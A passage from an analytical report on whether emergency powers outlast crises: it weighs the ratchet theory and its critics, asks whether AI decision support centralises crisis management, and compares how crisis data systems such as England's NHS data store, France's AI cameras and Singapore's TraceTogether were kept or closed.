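Habit is the hardest route to test, although Higgs gives it the most weight. After six years of rule by decree, Hungarians elected a prime minister who called its end a return to "normalcy". That is some evidence, though not strong, that people had not come to see rule by decree as normal, since voters had many other reasons to replace a government that had been in power for sixteen years.

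### Posner and Vermeule's objections

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) defend American courts' long-standing practice of deferring to the executive in wartime and other emergencies. The ratchet theory is one of the main arguments against that practice, since deference looks much more harmful if the executive never gives the power back. Posner and Vermeule find the theory's problems "insuperable".

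Critics of the ratchet theory mainly object that it doesn't explain what lets executive power rise but stops it from falling. They argue that a legislature gives the executive more power because a threat has made that power more useful. When the threat passes, the power becomes less useful, and the same legislature can take it away.

A temporary power can become permanent partly because laws are hard to change. Suppose that two chambers and a president must all agree to change the law, and that one chamber opposes a new surveillance power. After an attack, all three agree to it. Five years later both chambers want to repeal it, but the president wants to keep it and refuses to sign. The power stays without anyone having behaved irrationally, because the requirement for joint agreement that once blocked it now prevents its repeal.

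But friction would protect limits on the executive in the same way. If a scandal persuades all three to restrict surveillance, a later president who dislikes the restriction cannot remove it alone. So friction explains why changes last, but not why most of them should favour the executive. That would require crises that add to executive power to be more frequent or more forceful than scandals that reduce it. This may well be true, but it's a historical claim that needs its own evidence.

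Posner and Vermeule also doubt the theory's psychology, which seems to assume that people consent to emergency powers without foreseeing that the powers will last. People who foresaw this would refuse or insist on limits.

Legislators sometimes refuse to grant all the emergency powers a government requests. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) shows this for three laws passed after terrorist attacks in the United States and Britain. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House asked for authority to use force against any future "terrorism or aggression". Two days later, Congress passed a narrower version, limited to those responsible for the attacks and those who harboured them. The Bush administration also asked for the power to detain foreigners indefinitely without court review, but Congress allowed only seven days, with review. In Britain, Tony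 Blair's government wanted to hold terrorism suspects for up to ninety days, but the House of Commons defeated the plan.

These cases are good evidence that a crisis does not give the executive everything it wants, but they mostly concern how much power it gains. The same article is less reassuring about how much of that power it keeps. House Republicans insisted on expiry dates for many of the more controversial parts of the Patriot Act, over strong objections from the president's negotiators. Congress later made most of those provisions permanent, with slight changes.

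A temporary power can become permanent even when the politicians who grant it foresee that it will last. They can knowingly agree to this if they expect their own side to hold the power, or if the burden will fall on somebody else. The Hungarian MPs who let Orbán's government rule by decree, for example, belonged to the governing parties and could reasonably expect to benefit.

Another objection, from Posner and Vermeule, is that technological and demographic change explains the long-run growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. Cowen makes a similar argument about the size of government. Posner and Vermeule add that individual rights have grown over the same period. Some writers see a "libertarian ratchet", in which each war leaves people with more rights, but Posner and Vermeule reject that ratchet too, as the legal scholar Robert Pushaw notes.

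The objection is strong for the American presidency over a century but much weaker for Hungary. The decree power there appeared within weeks in 2020 and disappeared on a known date in 2026, and a slow trend would not produce such abrupt changes. France's 2017 law falls in between, since the country had been tightening its terrorism laws for decades and might have adopted some of the measures anyway.

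David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown, wrote one of the best-known replies, *No Reason to Believe* (2008), a review of the book in which Posner and Vermeule developed their case for deference, *Terror in the Balance*. Cole calls their position radical scepticism and argues that there are good reasons to expect an unchecked executive to sacrifice too much liberty. One is that the burden often falls on foreigners and minorities, who have little political influence. Hungary's migration emergency fits that argument well. Cole's reply explains why executives overreach more convincingly than why their powers last, but the two are connected, because politicians risk little by keeping powers that burden people who cannot vote.

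### Which routes hold up

The reuse of old emergency powers for a new crisis is the explanation that best withstands these objections. Posner and Vermeule ask why a power would remain after the danger has passed, but that question doesn't arise if the government can always name another danger. This explanation also doesn't assume unusual psychology. It does require the legislature and courts to accept the government's claim that the new crisis justifies the old powers, so it should apply much less often where they are independent.

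Conversion into ordinary law can also make a temporary power permanent, because a power that would have ended by itself now continues until somebody repeals it. Hungary's experience suggests another reason why conversion happens. When about 160 decrees are due to expire on the same night, even a government that opposed emergency rule will want to save some of them in a hurry. But a converted rule adds to executive power only if it gives the executive discretion over people, as France's converted rules do and a fuel price cap mostly doesn't.

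The argument that beneficiaries keep emergency measures in place is good for subsidies, tax breaks and agencies, but weaker for coercive powers. Court precedents can expand or limit emergency power, so an argument from precedent would have to show that rulings for the government are more common or last longer. The argument that the public gets used to emergency powers has the least support. The effect may be real, but neither Hungary nor France is a clear example of it, and Higgs seems too confident in it.

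Posner and Vermeule are right that no general law makes emergencies ratchet power upwards, but they go too far in saying that no mechanism exists. At least two mechanisms work even when everyone is rational, though both depend heavily on who controls the legislature.

### When keeping the power might be good

Posner and Vermeule's last objection is that a ratchet might be a good thing. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet had warned that politicians can use a crisis to get policies they already wanted. In their reply, *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), Posner and Vermeule accept that crises make new policies possible, but point out that many of these were improvements. They credit the American Civil War with the emancipation of slaves, the Great Depression with social security, and the First World War with helping women to win the vote.

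Those benefits are substantial, and anyone who measures only what governments gain in a crisis will miss them, but most are not examples of executives keeping emergency powers. Abraham Lincoln began emancipation as a wartime measure, but a constitutional amendment made it permanent. Congress created social security by statute. These reforms became possible because of a crisis and lasted because they were adopted through ordinary procedures. Pushaw also objects on moral grounds that a president cannot justify needless restrictions on liberty by the mere possibility that civil rights will improve later.

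In a more recent argument, the law professors Chachko and Linos go further and would let executives themselves make lasting changes in a crisis. *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* defends a test for courts that they had proposed in an earlier article, "Emergency Powers for Good". The test would sometimes allow emergency measures that transform policy, whereas the usual view is that such measures should be proportionate to the crisis and restore the earlier state of affairs. The crisis must be severe, the procedure transparent and the measure limited in time. In place of proportionality, the test requires broad agreement across party lines and a strict check that the measure does not unfairly burden vulnerable groups. It is meant only for stable democracies with strong courts.

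They accept only one of their three American examples, George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008, which the president-elect and leading figures in Congress also supported. They reject Donald Trump's use of emergency powers to build a border wall and Joe Biden's cancellation of student debt.

Schmidt and Kimbrell reply in *Unlawful Actions for Good* that even this example fails. Both work for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns to limit emergency powers. The Senate had just voted down a bailout for the carmakers, and Bush used money that Congress had set aside for financial institutions. Many in his own party were opposed. They also argue that agreement during a crisis can be illusory, because people rally behind the government and critics fear looking disloyal.

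Schmidt and Kimbrell make the stronger argument. If a measure can pass a test of broad consensus just after the elected legislature has rejected it, the test is too loose. Chachko and Linos reply that the time limit guards against agreement produced by fear, but it is hard to see how a time limit helps when the measure is meant to make permanent changes.

The proposal could still work if it separated the power from its results. A court could let the executive spend money or restructure an industry until a fixed date, when that authority would end even though the industry's factories stayed open. The policy change would be permanent, but executive power would return to its earlier level. This would work for a bailout, but not for a power to detain or search people, where the lasting change is the power itself.

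## Whether AI decision support moves crisis decisions to the centre

The Hungarian and Turkish governments concentrated crisis power by decree, without needing AI. AI decision support could centralize decisions without any change in the law, by letting a ministry see and direct what a mayor or fire chief used to handle. It could also let the mayor handle what once needed the ministry. Which of these happens seems to depend less on the AI itself than on what the software sends and to whom. Local staff tend to keep decisions when the system gives them information and to lose them when it sends instructions.

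The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Political scientists have studied whether crises centralize decisions, and economists have studied which software centralizes firms.

### Do crises centralize decisions anyway?

The idea that crises centralise decisions is old, and Driskell and Salas describe it as one of the most cited claims in research on organisations. Under stress, control is supposed to move to the top of the hierarchy, where dominant members of the group get their way more easily.

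In *Crisis Decision-Making*, 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993) examine the claim that crises centralize decision-making against comparative case studies. In their account, centralization is one of several possible responses. Sometimes authority moved down the hierarchy, formally or informally. In other cases, leaders avoided making a decision or the government was paralysed. They propose hypotheses about the conditions that produce each pattern.

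States also responded to Covid-19 in different ways. Toubeau (2026) classifies the 2020 responses of thirteen states with several levels of government as coordination, centralization or non-coordination, and gives the UK as an example of coordination and Italy as one of centralization.

A crisis can also centralize one part of a decision more than another. *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* finds that American presidents are especially powerful in crises and when they choose among options. Bureaucratic politics matters less in a crisis, but it best explains how officials draw up the options. A president may therefore make the final choice and still depend heavily on the officials who drew up the options.

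Paralysis is relevant to AI because overload is one likely cause of it. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard website about technology in city government, reports that a drone team may bring back 350 gigabytes of images from a disaster area. AI models can score the damage in these images and write summaries for emergency managers. If overload has helped stop ministries from running local rescues themselves, such software plausibly removes a limit on central control that was never written into law, though this is conjecture.

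### Information tools and command tools

The best evidence on software and hierarchy comes from factories. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) starts with two jobs that technology changed in opposite ways. A century ago, ambassadors could decide on matters of war and peace because it was hard to consult their governments. Easier communication reduced them to little more than spokesmen, while easier access to information let nurses diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

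Their explanation treats a hierarchy as a way to economise on knowledge. A person on the spot can either learn to handle a type of problem or refer it upward every time. In simplified form, learning pays if

number of times the problem arises × cost of asking > cost of learning to handle it

Suppose a district flood officer would need six hours of training to judge when to close a bridge, and each request to the ministry takes two hours of staff time. If the question comes up five times a year, asking takes ten hours, so the district should learn to decide for itself. If it comes up only twice, asking takes four hours and the ministry should decide.

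If software cuts the training to three hours, the district should now decide even the rarer question, because asking the ministry twice still takes four hours. If instead a fast link to the ministry cuts each request to one hour, the ministry should decide even the more common question, because five requests take five hours and the original training takes six.

Bloom and colleagues tested this theory on American and European manufacturing firms. The main information tool they studied was enterprise resource planning, software that gives plant managers access to pooled company data on orders, stocks, machines and staff. The communication tool was the company intranet. They measured plant managers' autonomy from head office in investment, hiring, new products and sales. Managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in plants with the planning software, and about 0.19 less in plants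 with an intranet.

The number of computers had no clear effect, probably because computers make it easier both to look things up and to ask someone else. AI may also make both easier, so a study that measured only whether an agency uses AI could miss two large effects on centralization that cancel out.

Firms that already trusted their plant managers may have bought different software. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP is based. A firm twice as far away was about 24 percent less likely to have a planning system, and the distance shouldn't otherwise affect how much freedom head office gives its plants. The estimated effect on autonomy was much larger with this method, but the margin of error was wide, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The paper later appeared in *Management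 Science* in 2014.

The study also discusses a rival theory, that technology automates tasks and leaves junior staff with fewer of them. The planning software did not fit that theory, since plant managers tended to have more autonomy where it was used. AI may fit it better, because a program that ranks districts for rescue automates some of the judgment as well as supplying information.

The theory applies only partly to governments. A company has good reason to let its plants decide if doing so saves money. A minister may want to decide anyway, because voters will blame him for a failure or because the mayor belongs to another party. Turkey's government replaced most Kurdish mayors for reasons unrelated to the time or money needed to consult them. Law also makes it harder to centralise decisions in government, because a mayor's authority usually comes from statutes and an election, while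 a company's head office can change a plant manager's authority with a memo.

The formula also implies that rare problems should go to the top, and great disasters are rare. Some centralization in a crisis would therefore be efficient even if politicians had no interest in power. But asking superiors becomes much harder when the phone network fails, so local crews then have good reason to act on their own.

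AI probably strengthens this division between common and rare problems. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission, finds that AI does best with hazards that recur often, such as floods and wildfires, and worst in new situations that its training data do not cover. So AI should help local staff most with problems that often belong with them already, and least with the rare catastrophes that they would refer to higher authorities.

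### Five steps from sensor to rescue boat

A crisis system can contain both information tools and command tools, so it may centralize one step and decentralize the next. Chu and Feng (2026), who reviewed 198 studies of automated emergency response, divide such systems into monitoring, decision-making, automated response and feedback. Dividing the route from data to action into five steps makes it easier to see who decides what.

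**Collecting data** used to be largely local. A ministry learned about a flood from town halls, police stations and river gauges, and a mayor had some choice about what to report. Satellites, drones and phone records now let the ministry observe a flood directly. This moves decisions towards the centre, because a minister who no longer needs the mayor for facts has less reason to rely on the mayor's judgement. But remote data have gaps that people nearby must fill. SAPEA points out that a satellite image may show how far a flood has spread but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water.

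Contact tracing during Covid-19 shows how much the design of data collection can matter. The system that Google and Apple launched in April 2020 stored records of nearby phones on each user's phone, and users chose whether to share them. South Korea and China collected data centrally from phones, transport systems, bank cards and security cameras. Only the central design gave the authorities a detailed record of people's movements by default. The comparison is imperfect, because governments chose designs that suited their existing laws and politics. The Google and Apple design also gave two American companies a good deal of influence over public health policy.

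Staff in an operations room used to merge the data into one picture by phoning around, marking a map and deciding which reports to believe. Software can now do much of this sorting, and whoever runs it decides which sources count and who may see the result. If only the ministry sees the whole picture, local officials will have to wait for its instructions. However, copying the picture to every town costs little, so a ministry that doesn't share it has chosen not to.

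Organisations can share a view of a crisis without answering to a single commander. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, for example, the relief organisation Rescue Global worked with researchers from a project called ORCHID on a system that combined satellite images, social media and reports from the public into a single display for different teams. The software ran on connected laptops in a control centre in the disaster zone. According to SAPEA, there was no single central AI system, and organisations joined and left as the response went on.

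**Forecasting** was centralized long before AI because national weather services had the supercomputers. AI may make it slightly less centralized, since a trained AI weather model takes less energy to run than a conventional one, and smaller versions can run on local servers. Local engineers also have a reason to test a national model before relying on it, because models often perform worse on regions or types of hazard they weren't trained on.

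The pressure to centralise crisis decisions comes from thresholds. Under forecast-based financing, for example, an aid agency releases money when a forecast crosses a level agreed beforehand. The official who sets that level may make the most important decision months before a drought, possibly without consulting the people who will manage the response.

Local commanders, who knew the area and had their own views about whom to help first, used to argue over how to rank options. Software can now give them a finished list, as in the Cologne exercise. The choice of ranking method can matter as much as the weights. SAPEA describes a comparison of two rankings of Burkina Faso's communes by social vulnerability, one from INFORM, an index based on theories about what makes people vulnerable, and one derived statistically from the same datasets. Many communes that were among the most vulnerable on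 INFORM were among the least vulnerable on the statistical ranking.

An official who chooses between ranking methods has considerable influence over who gets help. A local council that sees only its own rank cannot know that another reasonable method would have reversed it. SAPEA argues that people should not hand morally difficult decisions to AI, but a ranking for rescue involves such decisions even if a person approves the final list.

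Ranking can also move power from one ministry to another. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop where experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant. They concluded that the agency that builds and owns the AI could gain influence over the others. The best-funded agencies are likely to have the best systems, which in the United States could mean more influence for the Defense Department. This fits the Gulf War finding, because the agency that owns the software would help write the president's list of options.

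**Assigning resources** is the use of AI that most strongly moves decisions to the centre. Dispatchers and fire commanders used to assign crews mainly within their own area, and software can now do it across a whole region at once. Even without AI, somebody above the local level has to choose when two flooded towns need the same helicopter. But better software lets the centre make more of these choices, including ones about boats and crews that the towns could have handled themselves. This is also where AI most resembles a command tool, because crews receive a dispatch order rather than a forecast of what may happen.

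The European Union's AI Act classes software that dispatches emergency services, or sets priorities among calls for them, as high-risk. SAPEA interprets the Act as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in such cases. But requiring human oversight doesn't determine whether a fire commander or an official in the capital should provide it. The Act also exempts systems that member states use for national security. This exemption matters because man-made crises are the ones that Peltz linked to democratic decline.

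During the pandemic, quarantine apps in Poland and Ukraine moved a simple local judgement, whether a person was at home, into a central system. The apps told people to send a selfie with their location, and Ukraine's allowed only 15 minutes to respond. Crashes, delays and faulty recognition led to false reports that people had broken quarantine, and the authorities then had to send local staff to check in person.

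### When officials follow the machine

A fire chief may have the formal authority to make the final decision and still follow the software every time. In practice, whoever set the software's weights would then be making the decision. The five steps therefore describe only who has the authority to decide, and who actually decides depends on how often people overrule the software.

People are less likely to disagree with incorrect AI predictions when they have less time to decide. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a Pennsylvania State University review of 51 studies, describes experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants disagreed with incorrect predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67 percent of the time when they had 25 seconds.

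These times give a rough idea of how much longer independent judgement would take in the Cologne exercise. Reviewing its 202 high-priority tiles would take a commander about 34 minutes at 10 seconds each and about 84 minutes at 25 seconds each. If the same rates held, the extra 50 minutes would catch roughly one more error in every five. Many commanders would reasonably decide that they couldn't spare the time. However, these experiments took place outside a real emergency, so they are better evidence that hurry matters than of how often an experienced commander would defer.

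Inexperience and workload also seem to increase deference to AI. SAPEA cites medical research in which less experienced people agreed with AI suggestions faster and more often than experienced practitioners. During the pandemic, understaffed hospitals had to use clinicians without enough experience. UK health workers said the workload had forced them to drop their scepticism about AI support. The display can also push people toward agreement, for example through colours or prominent percentages.

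People do not always defer to AI, though, and sometimes avoid a system after seeing it make a mistake. In the Taiwan workshop, the experts wanted to know how the AI had reached its recommendations before trusting it, and they weighed its advice against that of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could therefore slow decisions down. They also warn that overconfidence in a system could make a group converge on its recommendation, and one of their experts compared the AI's presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

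These findings suggest that the same software could constrain a district more than a ministry. Senior officials have advisers who can question its recommendations, while a tired, busy duty officer mostly does not. If so, giving both the same tool would still shift some influence from the district to the ministry. This is an inference from quite different settings and is worth testing directly.

### The case that AI strengthens local responders

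There is a good argument that cheap AI will mostly help the people who previously had the least information. Small towns could not afford the analysts that national ministries had, so software that turns a forecast into a list of streets likely to flood may make a bigger difference to a town than to a ministry. Like the planning software in the factories, it lets local staff answer questions they would otherwise have to refer upward.

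The local flood forecasts in Dublin and Ningbo already fit this description. Domfeh and Dancy describe a project in which researchers worked with tribal governments to develop a chatbot for reporting damage by text, voice or photograph. The reports help the governments document their applications for aid. The project also used drones to help control wildfires and monitor water quality.

In other cases, it is hard to tell from the recipient's job title whether decisions are moving towards the centre or away from it. The damage scores from drone images go to emergency managers, who in the United States work for cities, counties, states and the federal government.

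The Penn State review includes studies of tools for both command centres and field teams. A drone-based platform that helps a command centre direct rescue teams reduced delays in decision-making by 25 percent in simulated disasters. An augmented reality system called Ajna, which helps search teams direct themselves by sharing the locations of people and objects behind walls, reduced the time their tasks took by 15 percent. We can't infer from these time savings where authority moved. Domfeh and Dancy group the studies under decision support, coordination, trust and training, and they add that many of the systems have been tried only in narrow settings.

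Rescue Global's experience in Nepal is more informative because it comes from a real disaster. Responders under time pressure let the AI draft a plan and then improved it. They also used the software to check whether the plan's assumptions still held, which gave them time to compare several scenarios. According to SAPEA, the system changed how the organisation responded to disasters. Here AI clearly made people in the field more capable, though a relief organisation that chose its own software is in a better position than a town that has to use the ministry's.

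The argument that AI could help legislatures is more speculative. A parliamentary committee that has to vote on extending an emergency could run its own forecast instead of accepting the government's, and AI might make this feasible for a small staff. But the committee would need the underlying data, which the executive usually holds, and without it even a good model would help little.

The main weakness of the optimistic case is that cheap AI helps ministries too. A town's influence depends on its abilities relative to the ministry's, so it could become much better informed and still lose influence. Its influence also depends on who owns the software. SAPEA warns that European crisis agencies depend on data, algorithms and infrastructure from outside the EU and may find it hard to change suppliers. A town that gets its software from a national ministry could be in a similar position, and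 the ministry could change the settings.

AI will probably strengthen local responders in routine floods and fires, where data are plentiful and local responders already make the decisions. It is less likely to do so in a large national crisis, when resources are scarce, the problem is unfamiliar and ministers most want control.

### Which design choices decide the direction

The most important choice is probably who can change the software's priorities and reject its recommendations. A national system is mainly a source of advice if a fire chief can change those priorities for her own town. But if only the ministry can change them, local officials are applying the ministry's judgement even when they make the final decision themselves.

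The default rule matters almost as much. Some systems act only after a person approves, while others act unless a person intervenes. With the first kind, a boat stays in town until the fire chief agrees to send it elsewhere. With the second, it leaves unless she objects in time. Her formal authority may look similar in both cases, but the evidence on hurried decisions suggests that she would keep far more control with the first. The drawback is delay, which could be serious if she is busy or out of contact. A sensible compromise would let the centre assign resources that several towns share, such as helicopters, but leave each town in control of its own crews unless it released them.

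Agencies can also make it easier for people to disagree with the AI. Rastogi and colleagues tested a policy that gives people more time when the AI is less confident and less time when it is more confident. Together with explanations, this made people less likely to stick to the AI's first answer and improved the accuracy of their joint decisions. In Cologne, a commander could accept the clear cases quickly and spend the saved time on the doubtful ones. This works only if the AI's confidence is accurate, and SAPEA warns that current models can be overconfident, especially when conditions differ from those in their training data. In an unusual flood, the AI might therefore be confident but wrong, and the policy would give commanders less time to notice the error.

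Nobody yet knows how much human control AI decision support needs in crisis management. SAPEA found research on this question for weapons, automated vehicles and health care, but apparently none for different uses in crisis management. An agency that buys such a system now has to choose the level of control using judgement and evidence from other fields.

Whichever design an agency chooses, a later government may be able to reverse it easily. A ministry that runs the software could use an update to take away a town's right to change the weights, possibly during an emergency and without a vote. If a statute gives the town that right, the ministry would first have to get the law changed or use an emergency power to override it.

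## Whether crisis data systems are shut down afterwards

Governments have mostly closed the crisis data systems that were useful only during the crisis and kept those they found another use for. Singapore deleted nearly all its Covid-19 contact-tracing records, and the British and German apps that used Apple and Google's tracing system have closed. England moved its Covid-19 data store into a permanent health platform, and France has twice extended an "experiment" with AI cameras that it began for the 2024 Olympics.

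Most of this evidence concerns emergency data systems in general. Of the six systems compared here, only the French cameras depend on AI. The others are databases, phone apps and software that applies fixed rules. Two studies of surveillance provide more evidence about AI, though many of the systems they cover did not begin as emergency measures.

### England's Covid-19 data store

In March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) announced a store that would bring together data from hospitals, laboratories and its telephone helpline. Gould, Joshi and Tang (2020), in *The power of data in a pandemic*, a post on a Department of Health and Social Care blog, promised that the NHS would use the data only for Covid-19, and that after the outbreak the store would close and the data would be destroyed or returned to the NHS. In June the health minister Nadine Dorries told parliament that the store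 would keep data only as long as the Covid-19 response required (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2020).

The store helped officials see where beds and ventilators were running short. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplied the main software. Faculty, a London AI company, worked on models and simulations, but the core of the system was a database with dashboards.

The legal basis for the NHS COVID-19 Data Store included notices that the health secretary issued under existing regulations. These set aside the usual duty to keep patient information confidential and required hospitals, GP practices and local authorities to share it. The notices expired on 30 June 2022, but NHS England continued to receive the data it needed for Covid-19, according to its *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*. Another part of the same regulations allowed these bodies to share the information voluntarily.

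NHS England then planned a successor, the Federated Data Platform, which connects data that hospitals and other health bodies hold in separate systems. In *Better insights, better decisions, better health*, NHS England said it wanted to keep the capability it had developed during the pandemic.

Palantir had offered its services for £1 in March 2020. It won a contract worth about £1 million that July and a two-year deal worth £23 million in December, according to Digital Health, a trade news site. In June 2023 NHS England signed another contract with Palantir, worth £24.9 million over one year, to move the products off Palantir's existing platform and onto the platform of whichever supplier won the new contract (NHS England, 2023). By then the products were also being used to help clear the backlog of planned operations, according to NHS England. That November a consortium led by Palantir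 won the new contract, worth £330 million over seven years, so the one-year contract paid for a move from one Palantir system to another.

NHS England began the move in March 2024. In the first phase, it kept the same data and used it for the same purposes, according to its *NHS Federated Data Platform privacy notice*. The Covid-19 platform is one source of the new platform's national data. The new platform also runs a product that holds Covid vaccination records, according to NHS England's *COVID validated vaccination events FDP product privacy notice*.

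Whether the government broke its promise depends on the part in question. NHS England controlled the data throughout, so "returning" them to NHS England did not require anyone to delete anything. The promise to use the data only for Covid-19 is harder to reconcile with the new platform, which also supports waiting lists, hospital discharges, purchasing and general planning. A separate promise covered records from GP practices, and the privacy campaigners at medConfidential complain that the government abandoned it to benefit UK Biobank, a medical research project.

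This is a fairly mild case of function creep. All five of the platform's permitted purposes concern health care. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that each hospital trust controls its own version and that the NHS removes names and NHS numbers before local bodies share data nationally. The case is good evidence that crisis software can last, but weak evidence that this gives ministers more power over individuals. It may also have been right to keep a system that helps hospitals schedule operations, in which case the mistake was to promise so confidently in the first month that it would be closed.

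In November 2026 the government extended Palantir's contract to 2029, when it will end. Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026) reports that the health minister James Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The government plans to keep the system under a new contract, possibly with another supplier, and still expects every NHS provider and local care board to join the platform by 2028/29, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

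### France's AI cameras

The French system uses AI to analyse live video from security cameras and drones. It alerts human operators to events such as an abandoned bag, a person entering a closed area or a dangerously dense crowd, and they decide what to do. The law does not allow it to recognise faces. The system is attractive because the national railway has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

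A law of 19 May 2023 authorised the system as an experiment until 31 March 2025. Police and transport operators could use it only to protect large or exposed sports, leisure and cultural events. The Olympics brought exceptional security measures and a high risk of terrorism, so although they were not a state of emergency, they are a reasonable test of what happens to a system after the event that prompted it is over.

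*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025) is an official committee's evaluation of the trial. The software was satisfactory at detecting intrusions, movement and crowd density, uneven with abandoned objects and guns, and very poor at detecting fires or people who had fallen. Its alerts led to very few interventions, and it added little where many police were already present. The committee nevertheless found a limited but real operational benefit and no infringement of civil liberties in the system's design or use. It left politicians to decide whether to end the system, extend it or make it permanent.

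Members of the Sénat concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several arguments for extending the trial. That is a sensible view of the evidence, but if a clear success would justify keeping the system and an unclear result justifies more testing, only a clear failure can end it. Some parts, such as fire detection, failed clearly, but this did not end the trial as a whole.

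Parliament first tried to extend the experiment in a bill on transport security. In a brief to the Constitutional Council, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) notes that the Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had no connection, even indirect, with the original bill. By then the original authorisation had expired. Parliament then revived the experiment in a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, but only until 2027, before the Games take place.

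In June 2026 a committee of the National Assembly removed a further extension of the experiment from a public-order bill known as RIPOST, as Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) had proposed in *Amendement N°CL318*, but the final law restored it. The experiment now runs until 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The police may also use the software around buildings and public places that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. Each authorisation can last three months, up from a few weeks, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat continues.

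La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, describes these changes as a strategy of small steps. The sequence of laws fits that description, whether or not anyone planned it. The laws have extended a trial of less than two years to about seven years, and changed its purpose from protecting events to protecting places that may always be at risk. But Parliament rejected an attempt to allow similar software in shops, at least for now, and the authorities still need permission for each deployment.

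### China's health codes

Chinese cities began using health codes in February 2020. A phone app showed a green, yellow or red code depending on a person's travel, contacts and test results, and people needed a green one to enter shops, stations and offices. Officials presented the codes as a way to let healthy people move around during the epidemic. For legal authority, officials relied on local orders and general powers to control infectious disease, without a dedicated national statute. The codes mostly applied rules to merged databases, so they did not need advanced AI.

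In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou used health codes against people who had done nothing to spread disease. Several rural banks in Henan province had frozen their customers' savings, and customers were travelling to the city to protest. Many found that their codes had turned red, which barred them from public transport and exposed them to quarantine. An official inquiry counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, including hundreds who were not in Zhengzhou. The city punished five officials.

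The punishments show that the authorities regarded this as an abuse, or at least found it embarrassing. But a few officials had restricted more than a thousand people without arresting any of them or asking a judge. Ordinary policing would have required officers at stations and hotels, some of whom might have objected.

China dropped most requirements to show a health code in December 2022, when it abandoned its zero-Covid policy. It also shut down the national travel-history app that month, and the telecoms companies behind the app promised to delete its data. Guangdong province later shut down several functions of its own code and said it would destroy the related data. There seems to be no reliable national account of what the other provinces did. The Zhengzhou case is therefore strong evidence of function creep during an emergency, but not of a system that outlasted one.

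### The systems that governments limited or closed

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. The app, and later a wearable token, recorded which other devices had been nearby. Ministers assured the public that the data were only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code, and the public learned that they had already done so in a murder investigation.

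The government had overlooked, or failed to mention, a power that already existed. After public criticism, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism. The government stopped the programme in February 2023 and deleted the identifiable tracing data, apart from records in the murder case. It kept some registration details so that it could restart the system in another pandemic. The new law stopped police use from spreading to ordinary crime, but it did not restore the original promise, since the police kept some access.

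In March 2020, Israel's government issued emergency regulations that let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, use its large counterterrorism phone-data system to find people who had been near a Covid-19 patient. The government presented the measure as temporary. In April the Supreme Court ruled that it could not continue without a statute, and parliament passed one that July.

In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to patients who did not cooperate with contact tracers. The government briefly revived wider tracking when the Omicron variant appeared that November, then dropped it within days. The court and parliament therefore ended this use of the system, but the Shin Bet kept the system. A later government would need new legal authority to track patients again, but not a new system.

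There was much less to dispute about Apple and Google's system, because the records stayed on users' phones. The companies promised to switch the system off when health authorities no longer needed it. England and Wales closed their app in 2023, and Germany put its app into hibernation the same year. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *NHS COVID-19 app privacy notice*, the remaining data from the England and Wales app cannot identify users, and the agency keeps them only for a stated period.

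### What distinguished the two groups

| System | Type of software | Use outside the crisis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's data store | Database and dashboards | Waiting lists and health planning | Became part of a permanent platform |
| France's cameras | AI video analysis | Security at events and exposed sites | Extended to 2030 |
| China's health codes | Automatic rules | Controlling people's movements | Mostly dropped in 2022; fate of the data unclear |
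| TraceTogether | Record of encounters | Criminal investigations | Nearly all tracing data deleted |
| Shin Bet tracking | Phone-data system | Fighting terrorism | Covid-19 use ended; system remained |
| Apple and Google apps | Encounters stored on phones | Almost none | British and German apps closed |

Governments kept or closed these systems mostly according to whether they were still useful to them. Hospitals still have waiting lists and the French police still guard events, but hardly anybody needs to know who stood near a Covid-19 patient. The closure of the tracing apps is therefore less impressive than it looks, because governments no longer wanted them.

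TraceTogether and the health codes fit less well, since the police could have gone on using both. But both depended on people carrying a phone or token and using it every day. Singapore needed the public's cooperation and had reason to fear losing it. China could force people to comply, but only by having staff check codes at many entrances, and the checks had become very unpopular. The French cameras and the NHS platform require no daily effort from the people whose data they process.

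Courts and parliaments made a difference when they decided whether or how a system could be used. Israel's Supreme Court, for example, narrowed the group of people whom the Shin Bet could track. By contrast, the French Constitutional Council's decision of April 2025 concerned only which bill could include the extension, so parliament could put it in another one. Regime type explains less, since two democracies kept theirs while China stopped using most of its systems. Six well-known cases are too few to settle the question, especially because journalists are more likely to report a broken promise than the quiet deletion of data.

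### Evidence from AI surveillance

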